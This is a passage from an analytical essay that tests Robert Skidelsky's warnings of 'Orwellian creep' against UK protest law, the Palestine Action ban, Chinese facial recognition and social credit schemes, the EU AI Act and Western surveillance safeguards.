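Clause 20 allowed a court to ban a person from protests for up to two years without a conviction. As Skidelsky described it, the court had only to find it more likely than not that the person had, at least twice in five years, carried out protest-related activities or contributed to someone else's. Anyone who broke the order could go to prison for 51 weeks. Skidelsky objected to restricting people's liberty on this standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, which civil courts use in disputes over things like debts. His objection is strong, because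 if the allegations against 100 people are each 51% likely to be true, a court applying this standard will find against all of them, though about 49 won't have done what was alleged.

Both powers became law, one in a narrower form. Section 11 of the *Public Order Act 2023* still lets police search people without suspicion, but only if an officer of at least the rank of inspector authorises it. Each authorisation lasts up to 24 hours, according to StopWatch's *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, thinks a related power to search people on suspicion could apply to glue, tape, rope and bike locks, so Skidelsky's complaint about searching people for bicycle locks had some basis.

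The orders changed more. Clause 20 became section 21 of the Act. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts to be able to hand down 'Serious Disruption Prevention Orders'* explains that courts can impose the orders on people who have at least twice committed protest-related offences or breached an injunction. Helping with a protest is no longer enough. But an order can still last two years, a court can renew it, and it can stop someone from using the internet to encourage protest-related offences. The search powers came into force on 20 December 2023 under the Commencement No. 3 Regulations, and the orders on 5 April 2024 under the Commencement No. 4 Regulations.

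Skidelsky drew a comparison with Russia and China but did not compare the bill with any Russian or Chinese law. His idea of structure also leaves out the legal limits on a power, including who can refuse its use. A search authorisation expires after a day, only a court can make an order, and Parliament narrowed clause 20 before passing it. His point about scale is stronger, because once a power is on the statute book, the police can use it ten times as often without anyone having to ask Parliament again.

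Neither power depends on AI, though Skidelsky did mention electronic tagging. The creep he described in the speech was in the law rather than in technology, but the two could reinforce each other. A ban on attending demonstrations is hard to enforce if a police officer has to recognise one face in a crowd, and much easier if a camera can do it.

### The ban on Palestine Action

In mid-2025, Skidelsky applied the same phrase to the arrest of his daughter-in-law's 75-year-old mother. Parliament had just banned Palestine Action, a pro-Palestinian direct action group, under the Terrorism Act 2000. Police arrested her for taking part in a protest and detained her overnight. He did not think Britain had reached "the full Orwellian state", but he saw an Orwellian creep that needed constant attention.

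The courts have since disagreed about the ban on Palestine Action. On 13 February 2026 the High Court found it unlawful on two of four grounds. According to AEJ UK's *UK government ban on Palestine Action ruled unlawful* (2026), the judges found that the ban interfered very significantly with freedom of speech, assembly and association, and that the Home Secretary had not followed her own policy. In a passage quoted in Jewish News' *UK ban on Palestine Action ruled unlawful*, they wrote that very few of the group's activities amounted to terrorism and that the ordinary criminal law could deal with the rest. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

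In June, five Court of Appeal judges restored the ban on Palestine Action as a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court heard a further appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved its judgment. A lawyer for the group's co-founder told the court that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions as terrorism. The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can count as terrorism even when nobody intends to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations argued that Palestine Action had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, while another Jewish group rejected the claim that it had targeted the Jewish community.

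Whatever the Supreme Court decides, the case fits Skidelsky's description of how powers spread. Parliament wrote the law for terrorists, ministers applied it to a group whose activities were mostly not terrorism, and police have used it to arrest more than 3,000 people, many of them for displaying support. The Court of Appeal also weakened one of the checks on this process. According to Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling* (2026), the judgment is likely to shape for years how courts review ministers' decisions on national security. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, concludes that an already broad law now comes with broad ministerial powers.

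The Palestine Action case doesn't fit his fear that control would grow unnoticed. Mass arrests are highly visible, and the ban has failed to quell support for the group, according to Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026). Orwell had wondered whether people would defend their liberties once they saw an unmistakable threat, and in this case quite a few did.

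### Big Brother or Big Other

Zuboff thinks Orwell is a poor guide to the companies that collect most of the data. In an article for *Time* on the seventieth anniversary of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, she argued that his readers had learned to expect mass surveillance and social control only from the state, and that this mistake had left them unprotected against business. Big Brother uses murder and terror to possess people's souls, whereas the companies' networks, which she called "Big Other", monitor people and shape their actions from a distance, without violence. It doesn't matter to the companies what anyone believes, as long as people keep producing data.

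Zuboff calls this "instrumentarian power" because it works through digital instruments. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real towns to find imaginary creatures. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid for each visit the game brought them, and the players didn't know anyone was steering them. In this case a company did change behaviour as well as predict it. Zuboff also thought Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had shown that the same methods work in politics. That is much more doubtful, given how little eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved American voters.

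If she is right, "totalitarian" is the wrong word for corporate surveillance. People watching for secret police may not notice that an app is directing them, and a law that restrains the intelligence services won't restrain the app's owner.

Skidelsky had a partial answer, taken from Zuboff herself, which was that state and corporate surveillance increasingly depend on each other. In his May 2023 essay, he gave the example of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the American government and for spy agencies elsewhere. Warburton, in *Welcome to our terrifying surveillance state*, reports a similar argument from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that companies have handed over or sold sensitive information to authoritarian governments. A government that obtains a company's records might take an interest in the customers' politics even if the company has none.

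Skidelsky also claimed less than his references to Big Brother suggest. He told INET that society had not reached the control Orwell envisaged, but that the road to it had shortened. Zuboff's objection does not refute that claim. A government that wanted such control would still have to add the terror and the ideology, but companies have already built much of the machinery for watching people.

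## China, the West and whether safeguards can hold

In his May 2023 essay *Creeping Toward Dystopia*, Skidelsky argued that whether a government takes over companies' surveillance machinery depends on who can stop it. He thought governments everywhere want to uncover plots, and compared their reading of emails to a scheme in *Gulliver's Travels* for detecting conspirators by examining their excrement. How far they get depends on their tools and on the checks and balances in their political systems. China's regulators care above all about political stability, so China was able to build what he called the world's most pervasive system of electronic state surveillance. European regulators start from individual rights such as privacy and free expression.

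Skidelsky saw a "clear and present danger" that the Chinese and Western models would converge, because Western governments also want national security and tend to put it ahead of civil liberties in tense times. One of his examples was Palantir, whose co-founder Peter Thiel, a prominent Republican donor, had reportedly persuaded the first Trump administration to give the company lucrative contracts for military AI. Another was the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which made exceptions for national security and defence. He ended with Orwell's observation that perpetual war, or even the illusion of it, is an ideal setting for a technological dystopia.

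The economist Tucker (2024) similarly argues that technology and liberalism reinforced each other for three centuries, but that new inventions now threaten to favour authoritarianism.

### What facial recognition does for China's police

The best evidence that AI helps the Chinese government suppress protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected data on 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, and on 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies. Agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture (a large administrative district).

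It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used rain and thunder, which affect how likely people are to gather but which police can't control. They predicted unrest from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, then tested whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police already had more AI.

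Where police had more AI, predicted unrest led to less actual unrest. With an average amount of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in predicted unrest raised actual unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where agencies had bought a lot of both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks.

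The main estimate is rough, and in its simplest version it is barely statistically significant. Extra AI also made almost no difference in quarters when the weather was neither good nor bad for protest. Beraja and colleagues explicitly deny that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Skidelsky was right that this technology strengthens the Chinese state, but the study doesn't test his explanation of why China has so much of it. Many governments without independent courts watch their people much less closely, so weak checks probably permit mass surveillance but aren't enough to produce it. China also had money and, by Beraja and colleagues' count, 7,837 companies working on facial recognition.

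### The missing national score

China does not give each citizen a single "social credit" score, according to Brussee in *China’s social credit score*, an analysis for MERICS, a German research institute on China. The social credit system makes little use of digital technology and deals mainly with businesses. Many Western politicians nonetheless imagine Chinese surveillance as a single score that follows each citizen.

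Some Chinese local governments score individuals. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 such schemes, which used different scales and sometimes lacked a clear method. Stanford SCCEI's research brief *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* counts just 19 cities, probably because it includes only schemes that combine rewards with punishments.

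The brief describes one of the most ambitious social credit schemes, in a city of a million people that the researchers call Meritown. Under the city's 2019 rules, every adult started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points in 389 ways. A person who abused a family member lost 50 points and could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. Seventy-one severe offences lowered a person's grade immediately, and a quarter of these were political. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. People with the lowest grade faced police monitoring.

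This is social scoring of the kind Skidelsky feared, since it punishes lawful political activity. But it depended heavily on neighbourhood and village staff reporting what people did, much as the Stasi depended on informers.

By 2019, Brussee writes, the central government had told cities that they couldn't use scores to penalise citizens. The city of Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and kept only the rewards. China therefore has some checks on local officials that Skidelsky's essay overlooked, though the central government can remove them when it likes. The central government is still pursuing social credit. In March 2025 it published 23 measures for a system with unified rules, according to gov.cn, but it had not enacted a national law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

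Even so, Chinese surveillance is real. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* reports that more invasive security platforms had advanced rapidly with far fewer limits. Brussee argues that a government with covert tools for suppressing particular dissidents has little need to rate everyone else.

### A Western idea in Chinese hands

In *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky described the mechanical philosophy as a Western invention that "western science and western guns" had carried to the rest of the world. If so, China's surveillance state is partly a product of Western thinking, and a West that came to resemble it would partly be following its own ideas.

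The history of social credit gives this some support. Brussee traces its inspiration to credit scoring in the United States and Germany. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden dissertation, describes the system as a response to a perceived moral crisis and an attempt to use data to produce trustworthy people. That is close to what Skidelsky meant by "engineers of the soul".

Skidelsky left open whether technology with Chinese or Indian values was "possible or desirable", but he was attracted to the idea that China had followed another path. In the Project Syndicate interview, he praised a history of modern China for its point that the Chinese, unlike Europeans, never cut the human world off from the natural one. This slowed China's growth, he said, but made it more resilient. He never explained how a civilisation with this advantage built the surveillance he described in the essay.

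### What would count as convergence

Britain and China both have facial recognition cameras, but Skidelsky's convergence claim was about the limits on using such tools. For it to come true, Western governments would have to be able to choose whom to watch without anyone's permission, ignore the courts, keep the rules secret and punish people for lawful political activity.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six AI systems, including British facial recognition vans and a policing platform in China. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary a lot between democracies and autocracies, but found features such as gaps in regulation and human supervisors who didn't really supervise in both. This is a useful warning about safeguards that exist only on paper. But Sania and colleagues deliberately set aside differences in scale,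 purpose and impact, which are most of what separates a van in London from the mass surveillance of a minority.

The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. According to the guide *EU AI Act*, the ban covers AI systems that rate people on their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. AlgorithmWatch puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. The ban is narrower than Skidelsky's description of the draft, and a scheme that only hands out rewards may escape it. Chen and Grossklags mention one such scheme in Bologna, a city app introduced in 2022 that rewards "virtuous behavior". It is rather like the Chinese schemes that Brussee compares to airline loyalty programmes.

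Skidelsky was right about the exception, since the Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security or military purposes. According to SAIG's guide to the Act, systems also used for other purposes don't qualify, so an intelligence service can't exempt a police system by sharing it. But the service could build its own scoring system without breaking the Act. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, calls the security exemptions a "cop out". They are weaker evidence of erosion than Skidelsky suggested, though, because the EU's treaties had already left national security to its member states. Safeguards in that area depend on national laws and courts.

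Police in Britain use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. South Wales Police began using it in 2017. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The ruling was a limit that worked, but it didn't stop the technology from spreading. In November 2026, Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* reported deployments in Westminster and Croydon as part of a campaign against knife crime.

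The Critic's *Big Sister is watching you?* quotes the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, as saying that when she was Justice Secretary she wanted to use AI to achieve what Bentham had attempted with the panopticon, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was talking about part of the criminal justice system, not the whole country, but her goal was still the panopticon, which Skidelsky had used as a warning.

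British law, however, is moving toward tighter limits. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). If the bill passes with real limits, British police will face more rules than they did in 2017, but Parliament will have taken about nine years to write them, which fits Orwellian creep better than convergence with China.

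In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, already a Palantir customer, gave the company a contract worth about $30 million for software to help select and track people for deportation. The contract brings a company that Skidelsky associated with soldiers and spies into civilian law enforcement, though buying software doesn't by itself remove anyone's right to a hearing.

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether AI companies could limit how their models are used. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and it responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A supplier's refusal is a fragile safeguard because the government can buy from a competitor. Still, the company could refuse publicly and challenge the government in court.

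America comes closest to converging with China where its surveillance rules are secret, because people can't contest an interpretation of the law that they aren't allowed to read. Intelligence agencies answer to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly sits in private. Crow's Nest reported that in autumn 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Ron Wyden demanded that the government declassify one of the court's rulings.

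Overall, the surveillance tools used in China and the West have become much more similar, but the limits on their use have converged much less. Those limits are weakest in national security, where Skidelsky said they would be, so his essay is more useful for identifying where to check for weak safeguards than for predicting what will happen.

### An arms race without brakes

By the time he wrote his 2025 essay, Skidelsky had come to think that any restraint on AI would fail in military development, because each country has to make sure that its AI is better than its enemies'. He acknowledged that enemies had sometimes agreed to limit weapons, as they did with poison gas in 1925, but inspectors could identify those weapons. AI is spread across drones, reconnaissance, hacking and command systems, so he thought there was no single thing to inspect.

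Skidelsky argues that such a race threatens freedom because it never clearly ends. If threats are silent and constant, a country is always partly at war, which in his view "portends the end of free speech, free assembly".

He applied this to British policy in the House of Lords in July 2025. In *Strategic Defence Review Debate*, Skidelsky (2025) said he was the only one of 39 speakers with substantial criticisms of the government's rearmament plan. He said the plan prepared Britain for a long war without a strategy for peace and made security the "organising principle of government", and he asked whether its authors had considered the "Orwellian implications". He also thought they had greatly exaggerated the threat from Russia. Other peers disputed this with a list of sabotage and assassinations, but one can take that list seriously and still worry about an emergency with no end date.

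The argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance at home. Refusing to score its own citizens doesn't make a country easier to invade, and the EU banned some social scoring without waiting for China to do the same. But domestic surveillance can affect competition between countries indirectly. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, in the two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest. Some of these products were commercial, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. If surveillance contracts strengthen a country's AI industry, its rivals have a reason to offer them too.

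### Stopping AI, or waiting for a plague

Skidelsky called himself a neo-Luddite and told Project Syndicate that he would stop all investment in AI except for specially approved purposes, such as relieving suffering. By 2025 he was arguing that innovation had reached the point of diminishing returns, with small further benefits and a growing threat of destruction.

A freeze on new AI would do little for freedom. Governments would probably exempt their own security agencies first, as they did in the AI Act, so the police might keep getting new AI after everyone else had stopped. A freeze would also leave existing systems in place, and these can already read messages in bulk at little cost.

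Skidelsky didn't expect anyone to adopt the idea soon. Humanity would first have to suffer "a plague of locusts", he said. In the launch lecture, he borrowed the social scientist Albert Hirschman's notion of an "optimal crisis", one deep enough to change people's minds but not deep enough to wipe them out. He also said in the lecture that the weaponisation of AI prevented any international agreement to control it, but less than two years later, in the Lords, he called for the great powers to co-operate on controlling it.

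The hope that people will learn from disaster is a poor one for surveillance, though it is plausible for engineered viruses or nuclear weapons. By Skidelsky's own account, control increases gradually, so there may never be a single catastrophe to learn from. A catastrophe may also convince people that they need more surveillance, not less. Skidelsky had noted that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to more surveillance.

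### Protections that already exist

In his Guardian letter, Skidelsky claimed that no one had yet suggested an effective way to protect privacy against the state's enhanced powers. Several methods do work, though with gaps, when a government obeys its courts, so his claim is true only of governments that no longer do.

Encryption is the hardest safeguard for officials to get around, because it relies on mathematics rather than on their good behaviour. End-to-end encryption would stop them from reading messages in bulk, but it doesn't hide who contacted whom, and it fails if someone breaks into the phone. Governments can also use the law to weaken it. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users in February 2025, after the government demanded access. British police can already require a suspect to reveal a password or face prison.

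Another approach is to collect less data. This protects people even from a future government with worse intentions, because nobody can seize records that companies never made. But companies profit from the data they collect. Crow's Nest reported in November 2026 that California's governor had vetoed a bill to bar sales of precise location data.

Those sales also weaken warrants. To get a warrant, officials must convince a judge before they search, so they need to suspect a particular person. Democracy Journal gives the example of tax inspectors who scan every taxpayer's emails and phone calls for words associated with evasion. This would catch more cheats, but most people would still reject it. The US Supreme Court extended the protection of warrants in 2018, when it ruled that police generally need one to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have since bought similar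 data from brokers without a warrant.

Bans work best when they take the equipment out of use. In the United States, police in Plymouth unplugged their Flock number-plate cameras after the council voted to end the contract, according to Crow's Nest. The council didn't have to prove that anyone had misused the cameras, and with them off, the police have no new pictures to search quietly. But a local ban covers only local cameras, and broader bans such as the AI Act's leave out the intelligence services.
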